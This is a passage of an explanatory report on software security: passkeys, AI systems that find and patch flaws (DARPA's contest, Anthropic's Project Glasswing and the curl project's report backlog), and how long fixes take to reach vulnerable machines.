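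Its strength varies, though. An e-mailed code gives little protection to someone who uses the same password for their e-mail, and Lee and colleagues warn that text messages have severe weaknesses. In a SIM swap, for example, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone, which then receives the codes.

A passkey replaces the password that an attacker could guess. The customer's device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the site. At each login the site sends a random challenge. The customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the site verifies the signature with the public key. A thief who copies the site's records gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in. Phishing fails too, because the device won't sign for a site whose address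 doesn't match the original.

Apple, Google and Microsoft have built passkeys into their systems since 2022. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, used an automated browser to look for passkey support on the 100,000 most popular sites as of March 2025 and found it on 9,397. The browser could not examine 21,802 of the sites, and 12% of the rest supported passkeys. Support was more common among the most popular sites, at 20% of the top 100 compared with 6.9% of those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000.

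Most of these sites had not built passkey logins themselves but offered a button such as "Sign in with Google", which customers can use with a passkey for their Google account. As with Shopify's five characters, one large company's decision affected thousands of smaller sites, but this time it benefited their customers. The program detected 143 of the 163 sites on a volunteer-run list of passkey adopters, so it probably missed some other sites too.

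The census counted sites, so it could not show how many people use passkeys. Google reported in 2023 that hundreds of millions of its accounts had enabled them, but Bhardwaj and Sastry note that such company figures are hard to check. They also found that the major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords. Where the password still works, an attacker can still guess it, so the password's guess number matters as much as before. Sites have reasons to keep passwords. Krause and colleagues point out that a password needs no extra device or app and is easy to share.

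## AI that finds software flaws: from contest to Project Glasswing

Unlike a weak password, which exposes its owner's accounts, a flaw in a popular program puts everyone who runs it at risk. A flaw here is a mistake in the code that lets an outsider do something the developers meant to prevent, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day until the developers know about it.

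Finding a software flaw, like guessing a password, is useful to both attackers and defenders. Both search the same code for the same mistakes, but an attacker keeps the flaw secret and uses it, while a defender reports it to the developers. The developers then have to confirm the flaw, write a correction, called a patch, and get users to install it.

### A hundred flaws and two searchers

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each have a tool that finds any given flaw with probability p. Attackers then find 100p flaws on average. Defenders miss each of those with probability 1 − p, so the number that only the attackers know is

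100p(1 − p)

If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, attackers know 100p(1 − fp) flaws that they can still use. The table gives both cases, with f = 1/2 in the last column.

| p | Attackers find | Defenders found these too | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if defenders fix half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 |
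| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools for both sides help attackers until p reaches 0.5 and help defenders after that. More generally, the turning point is p = 1/(2f), where f is the share of found flaws that defenders fix. If f is one half or less, the turning point is 1 or higher, so p never passes it and every improvement in a tool that both sides share leaves the defender worse off.

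The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, so that a flaw the attackers have found is no easier for defenders to find than any other. Two groups running the same AI model on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws. If both sides find exactly the same flaws and defenders fix all of them, the attackers' usable flaws at p = 0.9 fall from nine to zero. If defenders fix only half, attackers still have 45, only slightly fewer than the 49.5 they would have if the searches were independent. The example also ignores timing. An attacker who finds a flaw a month before the defenders has a month to use it.

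Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in 2019 using a more general model. It relies on contest success functions, formulas that convert each side's investment into its chance of winning. They call the pattern OD-scaling and found it in both ground invasions and attacks through undiscovered flaws.

Defenders are also less safe on their half of the curve than it suggests, because an attacker often needs only one flaw. At p = 0.9, even if defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers still have nine on average and almost certainly have at least one. The average drops to about one only when p reaches 0.99, and even then there is a 63% chance that attackers have at least one.

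### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. The answer was particularly important to governments that hoard flaws for spying, since keeping a flaw secret does little harm to their own citizens if nobody else is going to find it.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* used data on secret flaws from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, it estimated that other people had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year and 40% after 14 years. If others had found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, the total after 14 years would have been 56%. The lower estimate of 40% suggests that some flaws are much harder to find than others, which the 100-flaw example ignores by giving them all the same p.

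The other study, a Harvard paper called *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), cites Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. It went unnoticed for years until Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within a few days of each other. From a set of more than 4,300 flaws, the Harvard researchers estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Google's Android, the rate was 13.9% after 60 days.

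The estimates differ partly because the two groups looked at different flaws. A secret stockpile probably contains more obscure flaws, since easy ones don't stay secret for long. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model, presented by the security specialist Katie Moussouris, that fits this explanation. In it, attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software but only 0.8% in mature products, where the easy flaws were presumably gone.

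In the 100-flaw example, defenders also find a share p of the flaws that attackers find. An overlap of 6% to 20% therefore implies that p is at most 0.2, and lower if people tend to look in the same places. This suggests that the software of 2017 was on the part of the curve where better tools for everybody help attackers. The estimate is rough, because a year's rediscoveries are not the same as a single search by each side, but it is a starting point for judging what AI has changed since.

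### DARPA's contest

Measuring p requires knowing how many flaws a program contains. Nobody knows that for real software, but contest organizers can plant the flaws themselves, as the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, teams had to build systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source C and Java projects without human help.

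At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real bug, in the database program SQLite. Seven teams advanced to the final a year later, where organizers planted 70 flaws in projects totaling 54 million lines of code. The systems again found real flaws as well.

| Flaws in the final | Present | Found | Patched |
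| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| Real, in C | unknown | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java | unknown | 12 | 11 |

These are the organizers' own counts, from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, up from 68% at the semifinal, and took 45 minutes per patch on average. They did much worse on the six real flaws in C, as CyberScoop also noted. That is a small sample, but much of the internet's basic software is written in C.

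The 77% pools the work of all seven finalists, so a defender or attacker who ran only one of the systems would probably find fewer flaws. With that caveat, the final's results can be used in the example. If attackers and defenders each had all seven systems, each side would find 77 of every 100 flaws, and defenders would patch 61. Attackers would be left with about 30 usable flaws if the searches were independent, and 16 if both sides found the same ones. With an 80% fix rate, the turning point is at p = 0.63, so the contest result is in the range where further improvement helps defenders.

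The cost was low for both attackers and defenders. Computing for the entire final round cost about $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and the organizers put the cost of each successful task at about $152. A task could be demonstrating a flaw, patching one, or assessing a report, but an attacker would only need to demonstrate flaws.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) named Team Atlanta the winner and announced that the systems were available as open source. Attackers could download them as soon as defenders could, as with Crack and the 2016 password network.

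A contest patch only has to pass the organizers' tests, but a patch to an open-source project has to satisfy the people who maintain the code. DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who would apply their systems to important open-source packages and work with the maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 flaws by the time the program ended in March 2026. The next month, Anthropic began a similar but much larger effort.

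### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws. It was withholding the model from the public for fear of misuse. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

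The project's two parts have had very different results. In one, partner companies search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update, reports that in about a month the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

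Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code also fixed flaws quickly, patching over 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies repairing their own code without having to go through volunteers. Outsiders can't check most of this because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the flaws that partners find and quietly patch in their own products never reach the public record.

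In the other part, Anthropic scans open-source projects itself, reports what it finds to the maintainers, and publishes running totals. Coopersmith copied the first totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The latest, from Anthropic (2026), date from 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
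| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Share of those confirmed as real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The model produces candidate flaws much faster than people can check them. Six security firms reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had checked 17% of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Somebody had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without any independent check.

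Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports, but few patches had followed. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allows before it publishes a flaw. Some patches come out without an announcement, so Anthropic misses them. And the reports were adding to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded.

By November the first reason no longer applied to the reports that maintainers had received by May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. The unpatched share would be lower if maintainers had also fixed some flaws without announcing it, and higher if some of the 629 patches were for newer reports. With a fix rate of 12.4% and p at 0.9, the 100-flaw example leaves attackers with 80 usable flaws. The fix rate should rise as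 maintainers catch up, but it is still far below one-half, the level at which better tools can start to favor defenders.

As of May, Anthropic's figure for the average time to fix a high- or critical-severity bug was two weeks. That average covers only the 75 of 530 bugs that had been patched, and the 455 still open could only have lengthened it. A bug counts as fixed once the maintainers release a patch, whether or not anyone has installed it.

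### What counts as a flaw, and what counts as fixed

The 94.2% confirmation rate seems to conflict with what some maintainers report. It applies only to findings that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic sends those firms the most serious candidates first. It also includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or will probably never fix, for example because the faulty code is never reached in normal use. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

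Severity ratings show a similar gap. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, covers findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. In May, the outside firms agreed with 62.4% of Claude's high and critical ratings. A maintainer who sorts incoming reports by Claude's rating will therefore look at many minor problems first.

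Garrity, the project's most persistent critic, understates its progress in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which puts the number of fixes at 217, with only 15 added since September. KIberblick found that those 217, the entries Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, are a subset of the 629 flaws with a patch. Garrity's September article cites 421 patched flaws from Anthropic's dashboard, so maintainers patched about 208 more in the next two months.

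He also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence that other people had found the flaws first, which would have meant a high rate of rediscovery. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. His September article has better evidence of rediscovery, because it counts 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those cases show that independent searches do overlap, but they are too few to yield a rate to compare with the estimates from 2017.

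Garrity's count of entries in the CVE catalog, the public list that numbers known flaws, is better supported. He credits Anthropic with 442 of this year's entries, about 0.5% of the total, and found evidence of attackers using only two of them. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. The count doesn't show which. VulnCheck sells data on flaws, so, like Anthropic, it has a commercial interest in the subject.

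In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for the details. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's partial answer is the ledger, which contains hashes, as a password file does. Anthropic publishes a hash of the full description of each finding, then releases the description when the waiting period ends, so that anyone can hash it and confirm that nobody has altered it. Until then, outsiders have only Anthropic's totals.

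### Ten reports a day at curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool for transferring data that many other programs use. In May, Mythos Preview reported five supposedly confirmed flaws in curl. After hours of checking, Stenberg's team accepted one, which was of low severity. Anthropic later reported a high-severity flaw, which was a large part of why curl joined OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October.

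Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company created OSS Scanner because it had too few reviewers to validate findings as fast as its models made them. Enrolled projects receive the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) notes that by the launch Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Anthropic's November total for unreviewed reports was lower, at 3,225, after it had found that many of its reports were duplicates, so some maintainers had presumably sorted through the same flaw twice.

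In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that after curl enrolled, an automated e-mail arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Each claim came with its own report, and many had a suggested patch. In *Daniel's week* for 14 November, he wrote that his team considered five of the 45 to be confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the others to be plain bugs. That is a confirmation rate of 11%, against the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the scanner had rated nearly all of the curl batch as minor and nobody had reviewed it beforehand, which left the maintainers to do the reviewing that the security firms would otherwise have done.

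Stenberg was not especially annoyed with Anthropic. He had asked for the scan, and he thought that otherwise other people with capable AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one at a time. Anthropic's reports are only part of the workload. In his letter of 24 October 2026, before the scan, he wrote that curl had been receiving about ten new reports a day and that he had spent most of the week sorting them. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* counts 88,601 new CVE entries up to 29 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025, and says that most people who handle reports on open-source projects are unpaid volunteers.

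Maintainers also have more work to do after they confirm a flaw. Curl's October release disclosed 24 vulnerabilities, each of which needed its own public notice. Stenberg also secures three older versions of curl for users who can't upgrade, which took another 55 patches, as he recounts in *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. All of this fell within six weeks instead of the usual eight. A system like those in DARPA's final can write a patch in 45 minutes, but it doesn't decide whether a bug is a security problem or which old versions have it.

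In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report curl flaws of low or medium severity in public. High and critical ones would stay private until a fix was ready. He wrote that all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded" and that the project had to act to survive. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, so the change lets volunteers help assess most reports and write fixes. It also lets attackers read about minor flaws before anyone has fixed them. Curl's team judged the shortage of labor to be the bigger danger, which is probably right for flaws that attackers can do little harm with, provided the first severity estimate is correct.

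In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised in June to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. Checking findings before sending them seems to help. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller AI search, verifies every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That fix rate is more than six times Anthropic's, though KIberblick's figures are self-reported and maintainers can handle 120 reports far more easily than 5,000.

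AI is also increasing the number of people who write fixes. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, more people contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any previous year, and Stenberg thinks many of them did so with the help and confidence that AI gave them. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time because their quality was uneven. The maintainers use AI to help review proposals but still approve every one by hand. In the week of the December report, OSS Scanner sent another 25 low-severity findings, and the team put them all off until after the release due that Wednesday.

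## How long fixes take to reach the machines that need them

A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. Patch latency is the time from the discovery of a flaw to the installation of its fix, so it includes the time to write the fix and the time to install it. Writing the fix holds up curl and many other volunteer projects, but large vendors usually do it promptly. Murphy and Stone cite Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. By the team's count, vendors met the deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Murphy and Stone conclude that writing fixes faster would not secure most systems, because many attacks succeed long after a fix exists. Their main examples are two disasters from 2017.

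### WannaCry and Equifax

WannaCry was a program that encrypted the files on a Windows computer, demanded a ransom and copied itself to other computers on the network. It spread using EternalBlue, an attack that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret for years. After hackers obtained it, the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A working demonstration of the attack was public about a month later, and WannaCry struck in May.

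WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. It severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day. The damage would have been far greater if Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher with no connection to the victims, had not stepped in. Murphy and Stone object to calling WannaCry a zero-day attack, because any computer patched in the two months before the attack was immune.

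Equifax, which keeps credit records on American consumers, patched a serious flaw quickly but missed one old web application. The developers of Apache Struts, a free package for building websites, announced the flaw on 6 March 2017. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which circulated the warning widely and finished patching within days. Chinese state hackers got in through the missed application on 13 May, 68 days after the announcement, and Equifax took until 30 July to spot them and shut the application down. They took records on about 148 million Americans. The company later paid at least $380 million in compensation, and three of its top executives left.

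Nearly all of Equifax's machines had the fix within a week, so its average patching time would have looked good. Its problem was that nobody had a complete list of machines. According to the House of Representatives report that Murphy and Stone cite, Equifax relied on its employees to know which software ran where and to start each patch by hand. An internal audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching tools. Equifax missed its own deadlines for this work, which fell before the attack.

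### What a published patch reveals

Before a patch comes out, an attacker has to search a whole program for a flaw. The patch usually changes only a small part of the program, so comparing the old and new versions shows roughly where the flaw was. Open-source projects publish these changes line by line. The notice released with a patch also helps attackers, because it describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Vendors can hardly leave this out, since customers need it to tell whether they are at risk.

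Turning these clues into an attack used to take skill and time, so according to Murphy and Stone, many attacks began only after a researcher had published a working demonstration. By 2025, AI models were shortening that delay. One researcher had OpenAI's GPT-4 build a demonstration from the patches for a flaw in software written in the programming language Erlang. One of the paper's authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public descriptions and the projects' code-change histories. These are anecdotes, but they involve models much weaker than today's.

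A patch can also draw attention to similar flaws that it doesn't fix. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, that nobody was thought to be attacking. Within days, Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that had no patch.

Attackers can study a patch on the day it appears, but some defenders have to wait for it to reach them. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw found in 2014, had a simple fix that operators of ordinary web servers could install quickly. But OpenSSL was also built into industrial control systems, the management pages of firewalls and other products. Before customers could get the fix, the makers of these products had to add the corrected version, rebuild their software and test it. That took weeks, and it never happened where the maker had gone out of business.

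### Why the average time to exploit is negative

Time to exploit is the time from the publication of a flaw to its first use in an attack. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, keeps the best-known series, but counts from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives Mandiant's average as 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

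An average can fall below zero because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before there is a patch. Take five flaws. Attackers first used three of them 60, 30 and 20 days before the patch, and the other two 5 and 70 days after it. The average is

(−60 − 30 − 20 + 5 + 70) / 5 = −7 days

An administrator who installed each patch on its release day would have fixed two of the five flaws before the first attack. Prompt patching also helps with the other three, because more attackers usually follow the first. In the SharePoint case, Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit the flaw before the patch and three more after it.

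Patching is still worthwhile despite the negative average, though Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, rightly takes that average as a sign that attackers routinely exploit flaws before patches exist. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied from 2023, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed. They were most likely to exploit the other 41 within a month of the patch, and had exploited nearly all of them within six months. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days for 2025. The average can therefore fall because attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner, because they are finding more unpublished ones, or because defenders are getting better at noticing zero-day attacks.

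The average also leaves out flaws with no known attacks, which are the majority. Even among the 2023 flaws with published demonstration or attack code, 72% had no known attacks.

Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, instead measures the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps this list of flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. The measure should almost never be negative, because CISA has to learn of an attack before it can list the flaw. Rapid7 found that the median fell in 2025. It also confirmed attacks on 146 newly published flaws of high or critical severity, up from 71 the year before.

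AI probably does not explain all of this speedup. Mandiant's average had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, when AI models were much worse at this work. That was three years before Verizon announced, in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that AI was speeding up attacks "from months to hours". Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organizational failures. The figures for 2026, when AI systems began finding thousands of flaws, are not out yet.

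### How long installation takes

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the broadest data on installing fixes, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and with stolen or guessed credentials, such as passwords, in 13%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this is the first time in the report's 19 years that credentials have not been the most common way in. Flaws accounted for a similar share of intrusions in Mandiant's own cases, at 32%.

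Verizon also used records from the security company Qualys to look at how organizations handled flaws on CISA's list, which should be the ones they fix first. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to finish rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes for Qualys that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

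The median organization had 50% more listed flaws to deal with than a year earlier. If it had fixed exactly as many as before, the share fixed would have dropped from 38% to 38/1.5, or about 25%. The calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organizations fixed about as many flaws as in the previous year while the number they faced grew.

The 43-day median probably understates the delay, because organizations never finished fixing most of the flaws and the median presumably covers only those they did. Anthropic's two-week average likewise covered only the bugs that maintainers had patched.

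| Measure | What it counts | Previous | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant, mean time to exploit | Days from patch to first known attack, for exploited flaws only | −1 (2024) | −7 (2025, estimate) |
| Verizon, median time to fix | Days to finish fixing a flaw on CISA's list | 32 | 43 |
| Verizon, share fixed | Flaws on CISA's list that organizations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |

The −7 is an average over flaws, based on the first attack anywhere in the world, and the 43 is a median over organizations' repairs. Subtracting −7 from 43 therefore would not give how long a typical organization is open to attack. A given organization may never be targeted by the first attacker.

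### An example with half-lives

A simple model shows how the two delays interact. Suppose that the number of unpatched machines halves every h days after a patch comes out. If attackers have a working exploit on day t, the share of machines still open to them is

share exposed = (1/2)^(t/h)

| Unpatched machines halve every | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
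| 30 days | 50% | 89% | 98% |
| 15 days | 25% | 79% | 95% |
| 2 days (automatic updates) | under 0.01% | 18% | 71% |

When attackers needed a month after the patch to produce an exploit, an organization with a 30-day patching half-life had fixed half its machines in time. If the exploit arrives on day 5, 89% of those machines are still unpatched. Patching twice as fast only lowers that to 79%, while automatic updates lower it to 18%. If the exploit comes before the patch, every machine is vulnerable in all three cases.

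These percentages matter most when an attack tries to hit every vulnerable machine at once, as a self-spreading program like WannaCry does. Many attackers work through their targets gradually, so how long each machine stays open also matters. If an exploit appears on day 5, the average machine stays open for about 39 more days at a 30-day half-life, 17 days at a 15-day half-life, and half a day with automatic updates. Patching twice as fast cuts this time by more than half, even though it barely changes the number of machines open on day 5.

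Real repairs don't follow such a smooth curve, and the last few machines are the hardest to fix. Even in the model, an organization with 1,000 machines and a 30-day half-life needs about 300 days to get down to one unpatched machine, because that takes about ten halvings. With a two-day half-life, it needs about 20 days. The model also leaves out systems that nobody knows about, such as the forgotten application through which attackers breached Equifax.

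### Organizations at the trailing edge

Murphy and Stone use the term "leading-edge organizations" for companies, such as Google, that can and do invest heavily in security. Most others are trailing-edge organizations, which put off patches and understaff security. Murphy and Stone cite UK figures on updates and two-factor login, and a finding that only 19% of British businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

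Fixes are slow to arrive partly because organizations depend on old systems. If an organization wrote its software itself years ago, or the maker no longer supports it, there may be no patch to install. Even when there is one, somebody has to check whether the organization uses the affected feature, test the fix and schedule the change. Many companies have nobody to spare for this, and skilled applicants are scarce.

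Administrators also worry that an update will break something. If a patch stops the billing system, everybody notices that afternoon and the person who installed it gets the blame, whereas usually nothing happens if they put it off. Murphy and Stone accept that updating critical systems can disrupt a business, especially when the software was built in-house or runs on its own physical machines rather than in the cloud.

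Murphy and Stone also accept that companies have often benefited from delay. Skilled attackers were few, each attack took human work, and the police sometimes caught the culprits, so most badly defended companies never suffered a serious attack. Companies tended to spend more on security only after a break-in. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by making each additional attack cheaper, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 fits their forecast.

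A company might reply that a breach could still cost it less than years of prevention. Murphy and Stone answer that if attacks rise everywhere at once, companies that start late will compete for the same few specialists. They add that repairs are slow. Equifax had spent two years on a modernization plan before the break-in without reaching several of its main goals. Their last point is that even if the company's sums are right, much of the damage falls on other people, such as customers whose data is stolen or drivers who can't buy fuel, as with the shops that accept "123456".

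AI could also help these organizations keep an inventory up to date by reading network traffic and system logs, which would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. It could also tell administrators which patches they can safely ignore because they don't use the faulty feature. But every company's network is different, so each has to pay to fit such a tool to its own systems, and the companies that most need one are the least able to afford that. Attackers don't have this expense, because one exploit works on every unpatched copy of the same program. Murphy and Stone base much of their argument on two famous disasters and a handful of surveys, but Verizon's falling completion rate also supports it.

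### The cost of haste

In November 2026 several large organizations had technical failures within days of each other. In an Associated Press article, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe a worldwide Microsoft outage on 11 November that interrupted e-mail and other workplace tools, delays at JPMorgan Chase, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration that grounded flights for hours. Apple and the NSA also had problems. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and the Trump administration said there was no sign that attackers had caused them or that they were linked.

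The reporters add that organizations are rushing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered, and that the rush can itself cause glitches. The clearest case is the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to such patching. Microsoft said that its own outage did not stem from AI, so the evidence that hurried patching caused the whole cluster of outages is weak. Even so, the outages gave anyone inclined to delay the next update a reason to do so.

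CISA has tried to require fast fixes only for the flaws that need them. On 10 June 2026 it gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious flaws, in some cases down from weeks. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that hackers' use of AI was part of the reason. An agency can comply by fixing the affected system, disabling it or taking it off the internet. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four factors that determine how urgent a fix is: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them.

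At one large agency that CISA analyzed, according to CyberScoop, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If those shares are typical, sorting flaws this way lets agencies rush a few fixes and take time to test the rest, which is probably the best available answer to the growing backlog. The weakness of this approach is that a low-priority flaw becomes urgent when somebody automates an attack on it, and AI makes that quicker.

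The rule soon faced a demanding test in late October, when attackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites run on. *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026) and *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), both published on Tuesday 27 October, reported a deadline two days away. The order applied only to federal agencies, although the repair effort was worldwide. It was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

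### Four remedies and their limits

Automatic updates do the most to shorten installation, as the two-day row of the table shows. They also take the decision away from administrators who fear blame. But they distribute a vendor's mistakes as quickly as its fixes, so a faulty update can halt work at thousands of organizations on the same morning. Vendors can reduce that risk by updating a small group of machines first, though this delays the fix for the rest. Automatic updates don't help with software written in-house or products whose vendors have gone out of business.

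**Hosted software** runs on the provider's machines, and customers reach it over the internet. The provider installs each patch once for all customers, so a shop with no technical staff gets the fix as soon as a large company does. But customers then depend on the provider to keep the software secure. Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, 60% more than the year before. That figure covers suppliers of every kind, so it doesn't show that hosted software is riskier than software a company runs itself. Hosting does mean that one break-in can harm many customers. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into providers of hosted software, stole the digital keys stored there, and used them to reach the providers' customers.

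Customers can also misconfigure their hosted accounts, which no patch corrects. Only 23% of third-party organizations whose cloud accounts lacked proper two-factor login fixed the problem completely. Fixing half of the cases of weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

**Isolation** means dividing a network so that a break-in at one point doesn't give access to the rest. It is the only one of the four that helps an existing system before a patch exists, so it becomes more valuable as time to exploit falls below zero. It would have slowed WannaCry, which spread between machines inside each network. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) advises companies to strictly isolate internet-facing web servers and to separate backups and management systems from everyday accounts. But a server that customers use can't be cut off from them. Spies have also started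 targeting the routers and remote-access devices at the edge of a network, which often can't run the usual monitoring software. Attackers in one family of these intrusions went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

**Memory-safe code** prevents some flaws from arising, so they never need a patch. Older languages such as C and C++ let a faulty program read or write parts of memory that it shouldn't touch, and attackers can use such errors to take over the machine. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors. The EternalBlue exploit used one, and the Heartbleed bug was another. Murphy and Stone thought in 2025 that rewriting would help slowly, because most code in use is old and AI systems were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. AI systems have since become far better at programming, so that obstacle is probably smaller now.

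Even a complete rewrite in a memory-safe language would leave plenty of flaws for attackers to use. Equifax's flaw was in a package written in Java, which is already memory-safe. The three flaws Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Two were failures to check a requester's identity or permissions, and the third was the SharePoint flaw, in which the server treated data sent by an outsider as safe. A memory-safe language would not have prevented any of the three.

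## Malware detection when both sides have generative models

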